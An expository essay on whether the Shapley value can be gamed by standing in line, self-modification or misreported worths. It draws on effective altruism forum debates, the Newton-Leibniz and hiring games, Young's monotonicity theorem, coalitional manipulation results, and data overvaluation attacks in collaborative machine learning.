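# Can the Shapley value be gamed by standing in line or by self-modification?

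## The Shapley value and the worry about unearned credit

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies people who can form groups and make binding agreements. Economists use it to divide costs and profits, and machine learning researchers use it to apportion a model's prediction among its inputs. Some people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they have, use it to work out how much of a good result each donor, charity or employee can claim.

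*Cooperative Games*, a textbook chapter, opens with a party of adventurers who must divide 1,000 gold coins after beating a dragon. A natural way is to divide the coins by how much each adventurer added, but that depends on who was already fighting. A healer may add a lot to a party with a fighter and nothing alone. The Shapley value handles this by averaging what each adventurer adds over every order in which the party could have formed.

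The averaging also makes people suspicious. Most of those orders pass through smaller groups that never existed, so a person's share depends partly on what they would have done in circumstances that never arose. It looks as though someone might collect credit by standing by, ready to do valuable work, or by becoming the sort of person who would have done it.

### Worth and counterfactual value

The players are the people or organisations who share the credit. A coalition is any subset of them, including the empty set and the whole group, N. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the value that would result if only the players in S were present, and the empty coalition has worth 0. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in worth when that player joins it.

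The more familiar measure of a player's impact, the counterfactual value, uses only one of these marginal contributions. It is the worth of the whole group minus the group's worth without that player.

The counterfactual values of a group's members need not add up to what the group achieved, as Nuño Sempere pointed out in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*. In one of Sempere's cases, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can together fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units of good. If either drops out, the project fails, so each has a counterfactual value of 15, and their values add up to 30 even though the project yields only 15. Alice and Bob could instead each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, for a total of 20. But a donor who wants the largest counterfactual value prefers the joint project, since 15 is more than 10,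 and the world ends up with 5 fewer units of good. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in the separate ones, so donors who want the largest Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

Here the counterfactual values add up to more than the total value. They can also add up to less, and that case matters most for unearned credit.

### The formula

With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

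φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is a probability. Imagine the players walking into an empty room one at a time, in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely. The players in S can arrive ahead of i in |S|! different sequences, and the rest can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, so the fraction is the chance that i walks in to find exactly the members of S already there. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which i raises the worth of the room on entering. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Shapley values*, a topic page, describes the same thing loosely as a player's average counterfactual impact across the ways in which the group could have assembled.

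An example from Sempere's working notes, *Update Shapley.md*, shows how the averaging works with three people: David Burns, who writes a book; a "mad scientist"; and a man (the listener) whom the scientist tries to talk into something. The scientist is not very convincing, so without the book the scientist and the listener achieve only 0.4. All three together achieve 1, and no other combination achieves anything.

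| Order of entry | Listener adds | Burns adds | Scientist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener, Burns, scientist | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Listener, scientist, Burns | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Burns, listener, scientist | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burns, scientist, listener | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientist, listener, Burns | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Scientist, Burns, listener | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the averages do too. The counterfactual values in the same case are 1 for the listener, 1 for the scientist and 0.6 for Burns, which add up to 2.6.

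Sempere's online *Shapley Value Calculator* computes the value another way. It averages the player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size from 0 to n − 1, and then averages these n figures. Each size counts equally, however many coalitions of that size there are. So what the player could achieve alone has a weight of 1/n, and so does the player's counterfactual value, which is the marginal contribution to everybody else. With two players, the Shapley value is half of what the player could achieve alone plus half of the player's counterfactual value. With more players, the coalitions in between make up a growing part of the average.

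### Four axioms

Shapley did not just propose the formula as a plausible average. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets zero.
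- Additivity: if v and w are two games with the same players, each player's share in the combined game v + w is the sum of that player's shares in v and in w.

The reason there is only one such rule also gives a quick way to work out shares. In a very simple kind of game, some set T of players produces an amount c if all of them are present, and nothing otherwise. Anyone outside T is a null player and gets zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share c divided by the number of players in T. Every game is a sum of simple games like this in exactly one way, as long as c may be negative, so additivity fixes every share. The case of Burns and the scientist is the sum of a game in which the listener and the scientist produce 0.4 and a game in which all three produce 0.6. The listener and the scientist each get 0.2 from each game,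 for a total of 0.4, and Burns gets 0.2 from the second game only, as in the table.

Two remarks in Sempere's post could mislead a reader about these conditions. Sempere glosses linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, as "order indifference", the idea that it does not matter who comes first. But additivity is about combining games, and dates don't matter because v(S) depends only on who is in S. Sempere also suggests that the null player condition follows from the other three. It does not, because a rule that gives every player v(N)/n is efficient, symmetric and additive, yet it gives every bystander an equal share. The null player condition is needed to deny credit to people who could not have contributed under any circumstances.

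### Newton and Leibniz

It does not keep out people whom the group could have spared. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other. The *Shapley Value Calculator* includes this as one of its examples, with calculus worth 100 in arbitrary units and the assumption that nobody else could have invented it. The worths are:

- v(nobody) = 0
- v(Newton) = 100
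- v(Leibniz) = 100
- v(Newton and Leibniz) = 100

Without Newton, the world would still have calculus from Leibniz, so Newton's counterfactual value is 100 − 100 = 0. Leibniz's is also 0, for the same reason. Their counterfactual values therefore sum to 0, even though calculus is worth 100.

The Shapley value averages what each man adds over the two orders in which they can enter. Whoever enters first adds 100 and the other then adds nothing, so each gets 50. The method of simple games gives the same result. The calculus game is the sum of a game in which Newton produces 100 alone and a game in which Leibniz produces 100 alone, minus a game in which it takes both of them to produce 100. The subtraction corrects for counting calculus twice. Newton gets 100 from the first game, 0 from the second and −50 from the third, for a total of 50.

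This result is hard to avoid. In the calculus case, a rule that never credits a person the group could have done without would give both Newton and Leibniz nothing and leave the whole 100 unassigned. Efficiency requires a rule to distribute the whole 100, so any efficient rule must give some of it to at least one dispensable person. The same is true in every game where the group achieves something and could have spared any single member. Newton and Leibniz have identical marginal contributions, so a rule that is also symmetric must give them 50 each.

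Breaking the tie by giving everything to whoever was first would require information from outside the game, because the worths contain no dates. In this case it would also be unclear which information to add. According to *Who Invented Calculus?*, a college worksheet on the dispute, Newton developed his version first, in 1666, but Leibniz published first, in 1684. Modern historians almost all credit both. The null player condition doesn't break the tie either, because Leibniz adds 100 to the empty coalition and so is not a null player.

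The same reasoning looks much more attractive when the outcome is bad. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and make it freely available. The damage, 10 million units, happens as soon as the first of them does it. Each can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of harm. Anyone who rejects "the others would have done it" as an excuse here has a reason to accept that a dispensable inventor can deserve credit.

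Still, Newton and Leibniz both did the work, and the formula doesn't account for that. It uses only what each coalition would have achieved, so v(Leibniz) would also be 100 if Leibniz could have invented calculus but had spent the time on something else.

### The exchange on the forum

Issa Rice raised this point in the comments under Sempere's post, in response to a hiring example in which qualified applicants who do not get a job still receive a small share of its value. Rice asked whether people were constantly collecting Shapley value from the world just because they "could" have done things. Rice added that there are infinitely many theorems to prove, articles to write and films to make. If a person could plausibly have contributed at least one unit to each, the person's total credit would be infinite, "all without having done anything".

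Another commenter agreed that this was unintuitive and most disliked the feeling that people could cheat by standing in line. The commenter argued that they can't, and linked to a worked example in which Leibniz only pretends to have invented calculus. The commenter also argued that you can't cheat by noticing that something is valuable and then modifying yourself so that you would do it in the worlds where the group needs you, because in those worlds you would not have made the modification. They added that there were nuances, for instance if the need might arise in the future.

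Rice was not satisfied with either point, and was right about the first. The linked example has a Leibniz who could not have invented calculus, but Rice was asking about one who could have, so that v(Leibniz) = 100, and who "got scooped" every time. Rice did not follow the argument for the second point and asked the commenter to spell it out or give an example. The responses to that comment discussed the infinite total but not self-modification.

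The infinite total is the easier problem. Several commenters suspected double counting, and one proposed building a single composite game instead of many separate ones. Rice objected that a good notion of value should not depend on how the games are split, and that linearity seems to allow any split.

A small example shows where the extra credit comes from. Suppose there are ten inventions worth 1 each. Newton could make all ten, while Leibniz has time to make only one, though it could be any of them. If we treat each invention as a separate game in which Leibniz alone would have achieved 1, he gets 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. Additivity lets us add the ten games together, but in the sum Leibniz alone achieves 10, which is false because he had time for only one invention. The true game has v(Leibniz) = 1, v(Newton) = 10 and v(both) = 10, which gives Leibniz 0.5 and Newton 9.5. If the list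 grows to a hundred inventions and Newton can still make them all, Leibniz's share stays at 0.5. The mistake is to use ten separate descriptions of what Leibniz could have done that cannot all be true at once. Additivity itself is sound, and Rice was right to keep it.

That resolves the infinity but not the 0.5, since Leibniz still receives half a unit for an invention he didn't need to make.

### What counts as gaming

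A few undeserved half-units might not matter much if the Shapley value were only used to assign praise afterwards, but *Shapley values* recommends that people use it to choose what to do. Its example is a toy world of twenty people, each of whom can either be an indispensable part of a joint project worth 100 or carry out a project worth 10 alone. If everyone goes by counterfactual value, they all join the big project, because 100 is more than 10, and the world gets 100. If everyone goes by Shapley value, they all work alone, because 10 is more than a share of 5, and the world gets 200. Sempere also claims that, in general, agents who each maximise their Shapley value per unit of cost thereby maximise the total per unit of cost.

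The argument for this general claim is informal, as Sempere says. It covers agents with constant budgets who divide their money between projects, but not agents who can change the worths themselves by changing what they would do in someone else's absence or what others could do in theirs. If an agent can raise its share that way without doing any good, then maximising its Shapley value is not the same as doing good.

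Suppose player i does something that changes the worths from v to v′. The player's share changes by φᵢ(v′) − φᵢ(v), and the whole group's worth changes by v′(N) − v(N). The act is gaming if the player's share rises and the group's worth rises by less or not at all. Since the shares always add up to the group's worth, an act is gaming exactly when i gains and the other players, taken together, lose.

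Suppose Burns writes a better book, so that he, the scientist and the listener together achieve 1.3 instead of 1. Burns's share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the other two also gain 0.1 each, and nobody would call this gaming. Now suppose instead that the book stays the same but the listener becomes easier to persuade, so that he and the scientist would have reached 0.7 without Burns. With the book, the three of them still achieve 1, but the listener's and the scientist's shares each rise from 0.4 to 0.45, while Burns's falls from 0.2 to 0.1. By the definition, the listener has gamed the division, even if he never meant to, because his share rose although the group achieved nothing extra.

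This can happen in any game. If the worth of one coalition that contains you rises and all other worths stay fixed, your share rises by a definite fraction of the increase. If that coalition is smaller than the whole group, the players outside it receive less. The disagreement on the forum is therefore about which acts change the worth of a coalition that never formed and which only seem to, rather than about the formula.

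The crudest way to try to game the Shapley value is to pretend to have contributed. A player can also wait as a spare, able to do the work if the person doing it drops out, or arrive just before or just after the work is complete. Self-modification is a lasting change to one's own abilities or dispositions, including a binding promise. A player can make this change after seeing that the work matters, as in the forum reply, or earlier, while it is still uncertain whether anyone will need the help. Another way is to weaken the coalitions that exclude the player, by arranging things so that the others can no longer manage alone. One person can also enter under several names and claim a share for each, but this only helps if the shares add up to more than the person would have received under one name.

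## Pretending to have contributed

The simplest way to seek unearned credit is to claim it. The commenter who told Rice that people can't cheat by standing in line linked to an example in the *Shapley Value Calculator*. In it, Newton invents calculus and Leibniz, "mad with envy", pretends that he invented it too. The worths are:

- v(nobody) = 0
- v(Newton) = 100
- v(Leibniz) = 0
- v(Newton and Leibniz) = 100

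Leibniz adds nothing if he enters the room first, because he can't invent calculus. He also adds nothing if he enters after Newton, because calculus is already there. That makes him a null player, so he gets 0 and Newton gets the full 100.

The only difference from the case of genuine co-invention is that v(Leibniz) is 0 instead of 100, which cuts his share from 50 to 0. What he says about himself doesn't affect his share unless it changes what the two men achieve. If it does harm, his share is negative. Suppose the quarrel over priority takes up so much of Newton's time that the two of them together achieve only 90. Leibniz then adds 0 if he arrives first and −10 if he arrives after Newton, so his share is the average, −5, and Newton's is 95.

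So a false claim earns nothing if whoever does the calculation knows the true worths. The example doesn't show how anyone would find out that v(Leibniz) is 0. Only the outcome with both men present happened, so someone has to estimate the others. A historian who believes the lie will put v(Leibniz) at 100 and give Leibniz 50. A historian who thinks there is a 30% chance that Leibniz is telling the truth will put the expected worth at 30 and give him 15.

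### Young's theorem

The envious Leibniz is one case of a general result about how shares respond when a game changes. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, considered two games, v and w, with the same players. Suppose that player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w. Then i's share should be at least as large in v:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w).

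This condition is called strong monotonicity, and Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it. If i's marginal contributions are the same in both games, the inequality holds in both directions, so i's share must be the same too. This weaker condition, called marginality, also singles out the Shapley value among efficient and symmetric rules.

The theorem doesn't assume two of Shapley's four axioms, additivity and the null player condition. The null player condition follows from the theorem's own axioms. In a game where every coalition has worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, and so must also get 0.

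It may seem surprising that so little determines the shares completely. The genuine case of co-invention shows how it works, with the help of two invented games:

| Game | v(Newton) | v(Leibniz) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-invention | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spoiler | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint damage | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the joint damage game the two men are interchangeable, so each gets −50. In the spoiler game Leibniz ruins whatever Newton has made. He adds 0 alone and −100 when he joins Newton, as in the joint damage game, so he must again get −50. The total in the spoiler game is 0, which leaves 50 for Newton. In both the spoiler game and the co-invention game, Newton adds 100 alone and 0 when he joins Leibniz, so he must also get 50 for co-inventing calculus. Repeating these steps determines the shares in any game, with any number of players.

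Pretending to have contributed can't change your share if it changes none of your marginal contributions. This follows from the formula, and Young's theorem adds that no other efficient and symmetric rule guarantees it. If we divided v(N) equally, for example, the envious Leibniz would get 50, and his share would grow whenever Newton did better work.

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, point out that this independence might seem counterintuitive, because a player's share stays the same whatever else happens in the group, even if the total changes dramatically. But it also keeps a bystander from profiting when others do well.

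Young's theorem leaves room for gaming, but a player can gain only by raising the worth of some coalition that includes the player or lowering the worth of some coalition that doesn't. The listener did the former when he became easier to persuade. Strong monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that his share not fall when his marginal contributions rise. It does prevent players from gaining by underperforming on purpose, so Burns can't raise his own share by writing a worse book.

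### Groups that rearrange their contributions

Two players acting together have more options than one acting alone, because each can alter the other's marginal contributions. Basteck and Huettner asked when a group can raise its combined share without creating any extra value. Their example is a company that advertises through search ads, display ads and emails. Each combination of channels has a score for the customers it brings in. Email alone scores −10, because people take it for spam. Email and search together score 40, email and display score 1, and all three score 54. The managers of email and search want a larger combined share of the 54.

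They might try moving credit from one to the other. Suppose 12 of their joint 40 comes from follow-up emails that go out after someone has searched, and the managers now attribute it to email alone. Email's own score rises from −10 to 2, and the score for email and display rises from 1 to 13. The other scores stay the same. The table compares this with a less innocent version, in which the managers raise email's own score to 2 but leave the score for email and display at 1.

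| | True scores | 12 moved to email | Same, but email and display left at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Email and display | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Email and search | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| What display adds to email | 11 | 11 | −1 |
| Change in email's share | | +6 | +4 |
| Change in search's share | | −6 | −2 |
| Change in display's share | | 0 | −2 |

Moving the credit raises email's share and lowers search's by the same amount, so the pair gains nothing. This follows from Young's condition that a channel's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Display's marginal contributions haven't changed, so its share can't change, and since the shares still add up to 54, the pair's total can't change either.

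Basteck and Huettner call this property reallocation-proofness. If a group M has the same worth in two games, and the amount that any set of outsiders adds to any subset of M, including the empty set, is also the same in both, then M's total share must be the same in both. The condition covers lies about who did what inside the group, as well as binding agreements about how the members would have divided things up if the whole group had never formed.

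In the last column of the table, the managers have also made display look worse. Display used to add 11 to email and now appears to subtract 1. Display arrives after email and before search in one of the six orders of entry, so this drop of 12 lowers display's Shapley value by a sixth of 12, or 2. Email and search together gain those 2, although the company has no more customers than before. Search loses 2, so email's manager would have to compensate search's manager for the scheme to suit both.

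Basteck and Huettner define a stronger condition that blocks this as well. It requires that M can't gain as long as the worth of every coalition containing either all of M or none of it stays fixed. With three or more players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this condition.

To see why, let M be everyone except player i. M can change almost every worth without affecting its own total, and therefore without affecting i's share. So i's share can depend only on what i achieves alone, what the others achieve without i, and what they all achieve together. There is always a game with these same three numbers in which all the players are interchangeable, and in that game i gets v(N)/n. Complete protection against groups that rearrange their contributions therefore means paying every null player a full share, which would be a poor trade for anyone worried about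 people standing in line.

Basteck and Huettner's other condition, weak coalitional monotonicity, concerns groups that hide what they can do. It requires that if a group's worth falls and every other group's worth stays the same, the first group's total share doesn't rise. Suppose the managers of email and search report a joint score of 34 instead of 40. Display then appears to add 20 to the pair instead of 14. Display comes last in two of the six orders, so its share rises by a third of the extra 6, and the pair loses 2.

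Their main theorem is that, except when there are exactly two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric, reallocation-proof and weakly coalitionally monotonic and that gives null players nothing. With two players, efficiency alone guarantees reallocation-proofness, which leaves room for other rules. The theorem also holds if we consider only games in which two separate groups never achieve less by joining forces. In such games outsiders may be unable to detect a reallocation, because the group can secretly stay together and pay each part what it claims to be worth, so the only defence is a rule under which the group gains nothing by reallocating.

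The nucleolus, a rival rule that keeps the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, meets all of these conditions except reallocation-proofness. Basteck and Huettner see the nucleolus as protecting against groups that might break away, and the Shapley value as protecting against groups that stay and change the game from inside.

Neither of the two conditions rules out exaggeration. If the managers report a joint score of 46 instead of 40, they gain 2, by the reverse of the calculation above. Reallocation-proofness doesn't apply, because the worth of the pair has changed, and weak coalitional monotonicity forbids only gains from a lower worth. A rule that gives more for higher worths will also give more for higher reported worths unless someone checks the reports.

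### Misreporting the worths

The theorems can't provide that check, because they take the worths as given. Shapley stated this assumption in an axiom that most modern accounts leave out. According to *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024), his original first axiom was that a player's value depends only on the characteristic function v, which lists the worth of every coalition. When people divide a cost, for instance, their shares depend on how much each coalition would have to pay, but not on how the cost would arise. The formula therefore produces shares even if the listed worths are false.

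This has become a practical problem in machine learning. Companies that can't share their data, for legal or commercial reasons, can still train a model together, with each keeping its own data and a server coordinating the training. The server may then use the Shapley value to set each company's payment or to select whose data to use next time. It already has v(N), the performance of the finished model. To find the other worths, it needs the companies to train new models on subsets of the data, and it can't easily check what they put in.

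Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, worked out how a company could exploit this. Each company's data comes in several blocks, which are the players, and a company's share is the sum of its blocks' shares. For any subset that includes some of its data, the company gains from a better result if its blocks make up a larger fraction of the subset than of the full data, and from a worse result if they make up a smaller fraction.

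A company can sometimes gain by making a model worse. Suppose company A has two blocks, a₁ and a₂, and company B has one block, b. When the server trains a model on a₁ and b, A holds half of the subset but two thirds of the full data, so it wants that model to be bad. If A feeds in corrupted data and the model's measured worth falls by 6, a₁ loses 1 because it appears to add less to b, but a₂ gains 2 because it appears to add more to a₁ and b. A gains 1 overall and B loses 1, while the finished model is as good as before.

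Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, each divided into 11 or 12 blocks among three companies, over 90 runs with a randomly chosen attacker. In the first setting, the companies held different records of the same kind. The attacker corrupted its data to make a result worse. To make a result better, it submitted all of its data although the server had asked for only part. In the other two settings, it was hard to improve a result by adding data, so the attacker only corrupted its data.

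| What differed between the companies' data | Attacker's Shapley value | Others' combined Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The records (apartment rentals) | +139% | −69.7% |
| The features recorded (bank marketing) | +106% | −53.2% |
| Both (health data) | +210% | −106% |

In absolute terms, the attacker gained exactly what the others lost, because the shares still had to add up to the finished model's value, v(N). In the health data, the others' combined share fell below zero. The attack was pure gaming, because v(N) was fixed before it began.

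Switching to counterfactual value would not have helped. Whenever the server leaves out one of an attacker's blocks, the attacker can corrupt its remaining data, which makes the missing block look indispensable. In the apartment data this raised the attacker's total from about 0.004 to about 2, although the finished model was worth only about 0.9. The others lost nothing, because counterfactual values don't have to add up to any fixed total. Zheng and colleagues showed that every linear rule is a weighted sum of the worths, so an attacker knows which measurements to push up and which to push down.

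The false shares are unfair, and they can also lead to bad decisions about where to put resources. When the server used the Shapley value to pick the two best blocks of apartment data, the resulting model was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5% accurate after an attack. In the bank data, however, the accuracy with two blocks rose slightly after an attack.

Zheng and colleagues propose a repair called Truth-Shapley. It treats each company as a single player, so each training run used to calculate a company's total includes either all of that company's data or none of it. The company's share rises with the result of every run it takes part in, and corrupting its data can only lower that share. A further Shapley calculation divides the company's total among its blocks. In all three settings the attack had no effect on the shares. The repair works for companies whose identities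 are fixed. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) treats entering under several names as a separate form of attack.

Truth-Shapley removes the reward for submitting data that performs worse than a company's true dataset, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from submitting data that performs better. To rule that out, Zheng and colleagues assume that each company believes its true dataset would give the best result of anything it could submit. They argue that the company would otherwise have used the better data to train the real model. This is reasonable if the company had the same data available both times, but less so if it could acquire better data after the real training and use it only for the valuation.

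The same difficulty would arise if someone tested the envious Leibniz by asking him to invent calculus alone. He would fail, and the historian would correctly set v(Leibniz) to 0. But if he had read Newton's papers before the test, he might pass it and receive 50 for an invention he could not have made without Newton.

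## Standing in line as a real substitute

Someone who could have done the work doesn't need to borrow Newton's papers. Rice's original complaint was about people like this, the qualified but unsuccessful applicants in Sempere's hiring example. They make no false claims, and the worths describe their abilities correctly. Young's theorem doesn't rule out credit for them, because a qualified applicant adds something to some coalitions.

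### The hiring game

One employer has a job to fill, and n equally able applicants are otherwise idle. Whoever gets the job will produce 100. A coalition is therefore worth 100 if it contains the employer and at least one applicant, and 0 otherwise.

The players enter a room in random order. The employer adds 100 unless they enter first, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so the employer's share is 100n/(n + 1). An applicant adds 100 only by entering second, straight after the employer. The employer enters first with probability 1/(n + 1), and a given applicant then enters second with probability 1/n, so each applicant's share is 100/(n(n + 1)).

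| Applicants | Employer | Each applicant | All applicants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.67 | 16.67 | 33.33 |
| 3 | 75 | 8.33 | 25 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 85.71 | 2.38 | 14.29 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 1.79 | 12.5 |

The worths don't depend on who got the job, so the applicant who does the work gets the same share as those who stay at home. Under counterfactual value, the employer would get 100 and each applicant 0 if there were two or more applicants.

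Sempere's *Shapley values* gives shares of 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants, but these are the shares for six. The *Shapley Value Calculator* lists the same case with six applicants, who make seven players with the employer, so Sempere probably counted the employer as an applicant. The same mistake would explain Sempere's unproved guess that the employer's fraction is (n − 1)/n with n applicants, which is correct if n is instead the number of players.

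Shapley (1967) had already solved a more general version of the hiring game in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, with a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. A landlord who enters the room after k peasants adds whatever crop k peasants can grow. The landlord's share is therefore the average crop over every possible number of peasants, from none to all. The hiring game is the special case in which a single peasant can bring in the whole harvest.

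In another of Shapley's models, some traders own one left glove each and others own one right glove each. A pair is worth $1 and an unpaired glove is worth nothing. A market with one left glove and several right ones is the hiring game again, and Shapley's table gives the same fractions as the one above. In the same table, when there are seven left gloves and eight right ones, each owner of a right glove gets about 34 cents, even though one right glove must go unused. In a competitive market, the price of right gloves would be zero.

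Shapley justified these 34 cents by bargaining power. If two of the eight withdrew from the market, right gloves would become the scarce ones, and the threat to withdraw might be credible enough to raise their price. This is a good reason when people are haggling over money, but a weaker one when they are dividing the credit for a good deed, since nobody had to win over the spare applicants to get the job done.

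### Who pays for a newcomer

When one more applicant joins the n already waiting, the newcomer gets 100/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The employer's share rises by the same amount, from 100n/(n + 1) to 100(n + 1)/(n + 2). The group still produces 100, so the earlier applicants together lose twice that amount. For example, when a second applicant joins the first, the newcomer and the employer each gain 16.67, and the first applicant's share drops from 50 to 16.67.

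The two gains are equal because, under the Shapley value, any two players gain equally from each other's presence. The newcomer gets 16.67 with the employer and would get nothing without the employer, so the employer must gain 16.67 from the newcomer's presence. The employer's gain also makes sense as the result of bargaining, since an employer with two candidates can play them off against each other.

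Joining the queue is therefore gaming. A real substitute can collect credit by standing in line, although a fraud can't. (A spare whom the group might really need is a different matter, because then expected output rises too.)

Charities can be in the same position. Sempere considers a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) commits $1 million to bednets. If AMF had contributed nothing, DFID, the British government's aid department at the time, would have contributed $500,000. In the simplest version, DFID can't use that money for anything except nets. AMF alone would provide $1 million worth of nets, DFID alone would provide $500,000 worth, and the two together provide $1 million worth. DFID's Shapley value is the average of the $500,000 it would provide alone and the $0 it adds to AMF's contribution, so it gets $250,000 of the credit even though it buys no nets. AMF gets the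 other $750,000.

A substitute can also get credit while doing other work. In another version, DFID spends its $500,000 on something half as valuable as the nets, which does $250,000 worth of good. Its Shapley value is then $375,000. The extra $125,000 is credit for nets it would have bought if AMF hadn't.

### When queueing costs something

So far, joining the queue has only moved credit around. It starts to do harm once people spend time or money on becoming available.

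Suppose a job needs no employer and any one of n people can produce 100 alone, as Newton and Leibniz could. The n people are interchangeable, so each gets 100/n. If getting ready costs each person 5, the first to do so creates a net gain of 95. Everyone after that adds nothing, but still has reason to join as long as 100/n is at least 5. People therefore keep joining until there are 20 of them, each with a share that just covers the cost. Their combined costs are then 100, the full value of the job.

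In the hiring game the queue is much shorter, because a new applicant must share the proceeds with the employer, who is scarce. An applicant's share therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the length of the queue. A fourth applicant gets 5 and breaks even, while a fifth would get only 3.33, so entry stops at 4. The total cost is 20, of which 15 is waste. The applicants end up with nothing after costs, and the employer has 80. At a cost of 1 each, entry would stop at 9 applicants, compared with 100 people when no employer is needed.

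Under counterfactual value neither queue would form. A second person would add nothing, get nothing and have no reason to pay 5.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules in a setting close to this one. A platform, such as a video site, has a fixed budget for paying contributors. It can see who takes part but doesn't know what taking part costs them, and each extra contributor adds less to a large group than to a small one. The platform could divide the budget in proportion to the contributors' Shapley values. It could instead pay by counterfactual value, so that a contributor without whom the total value would fall by a tenth gets a tenth of the budget.

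Under the counterfactual payments there is always a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their own decision. The proof multiplies the value of the group's work by (1 − cost/budget) for each participant and shows that the product rises whenever someone makes a profitable change. With a budget of 100 and the job that needs no employer, the product is 0 when nobody takes part, 95 with one person and 90.25 with two, and it keeps falling as more join. So people leave until only one remains. Under Shapley payments there may be no pure Nash equilibrium, even when every cost is tiny compared with the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues found this surprising because Shapley shares always allow one in many related problems.

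They also proved that, when each cost is small, every pure Nash equilibrium under counterfactual payments has at least about half the value of the best group that the budget could cover. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more. Shapley payments achieve about the same half when people adjust their choices through certain kinds of learning, so they don't look much worse on this measure. But the measure counts only what the platform receives. The job is worth 100 to the platform whether one person gets ready or twenty do, so the measure shows no loss even when the combined costs of getting ready equal the entire benefit.

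### Standing in many lines

If standing in one line earns a person credit, they might try to stand in many. This was Rice's worry about infinite credit, and a case with more than one worker shows how far it still applies.

Ten specialists each do a job worth 100. One standby could fill any single vacancy but can't do two jobs at once. If we treat each job as a separate game, either the specialist or the standby could have done it alone, so they get 50 each. Over ten games the standby collects 500, ten times what each specialist gets for doing a full job.

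In the combined game, a coalition of k specialists achieves 100 × k. Adding the standby raises this by 100 if any job is vacant and by nothing if all ten specialists are already there. The standby therefore adds 100 unless he enters last, which happens in one in 11 of the possible orders. His share is 100 × 10/11 = 1000/11, or about 90.9.

The 500 comes from the same misuse of additivity that gave Leibniz half the credit for ten inventions when he had time for only one. In the sum of the ten separate games, the standby alone achieves 1,000, but in reality the standby alone achieves only 100. If the standby had written a program that could do all ten jobs at once, the sum would be correct and the 500 would be legitimate, at least by the standards of the Shapley value.

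With m jobs, the standby gets a total of 50m from the separate games, which grows without limit, but only 100m/(m + 1) from the combined game. The combined amount stays below 100 because a standby who can do only one job never adds more than 100 to any coalition, however many lines he stands in.

The standby's remaining credit is still large, at 50 for one job, 90.9 for ten jobs and 99 for a hundred. In the combined game, each specialist also gets 90.9, the same as the standby, who did nothing but could have replaced any one of them. All 11 people are interchangeable because any group of up to ten of them, with or without the standby, achieves 100 per member.

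### Crowding onto popular projects

At least on a simple reading, a forum commenter's test contradicts Sempere's claim that agents who maximise their Shapley value per unit of cost also maximise the total. If the claim were true, nobody would waste resources on standing in line.

A donor has $5,000 and can fund one of two projects. The first would save three lives and has room for only $5,000, and there is a 99.9% chance that another donor will fund it no matter what. The second would save one life and has no other source of money. If the donor picks the first project, the worths in expected lives are 3 for the donor alone, 2.997 for the other donor alone, and 3 for both together.

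| | Popular project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by both donors | 3 | 3.997 |
| Donor's counterfactual value | 0.003 | 1 |
| Donor's Shapley value | 1.5015 | 1 |

A donor who chooses projects by Shapley value funds the popular one, which puts the donor in the same position as someone standing in line. On average, this choice saves almost one life fewer.

Sempere's informal proof treats every dollar as an agent. Money goes first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, which is supposed to make the total value as large as possible. But a project can keep attracting money after it is fully funded. Suppose both donors put $5,000 into the popular project. The 10,000 dollars are interchangeable, so each gets credit for 0.0003 lives. In the neglected project, each of 5,000 dollars would get credit for only 0.0002, so the dollars stay in the popular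 project even though half of them are useless. Sempere adds that using marginal cost-effectiveness leads to the same conclusion, but here it leads to the opposite one, because the second $5,000 saves nobody in the popular project and one person in the neglected one.

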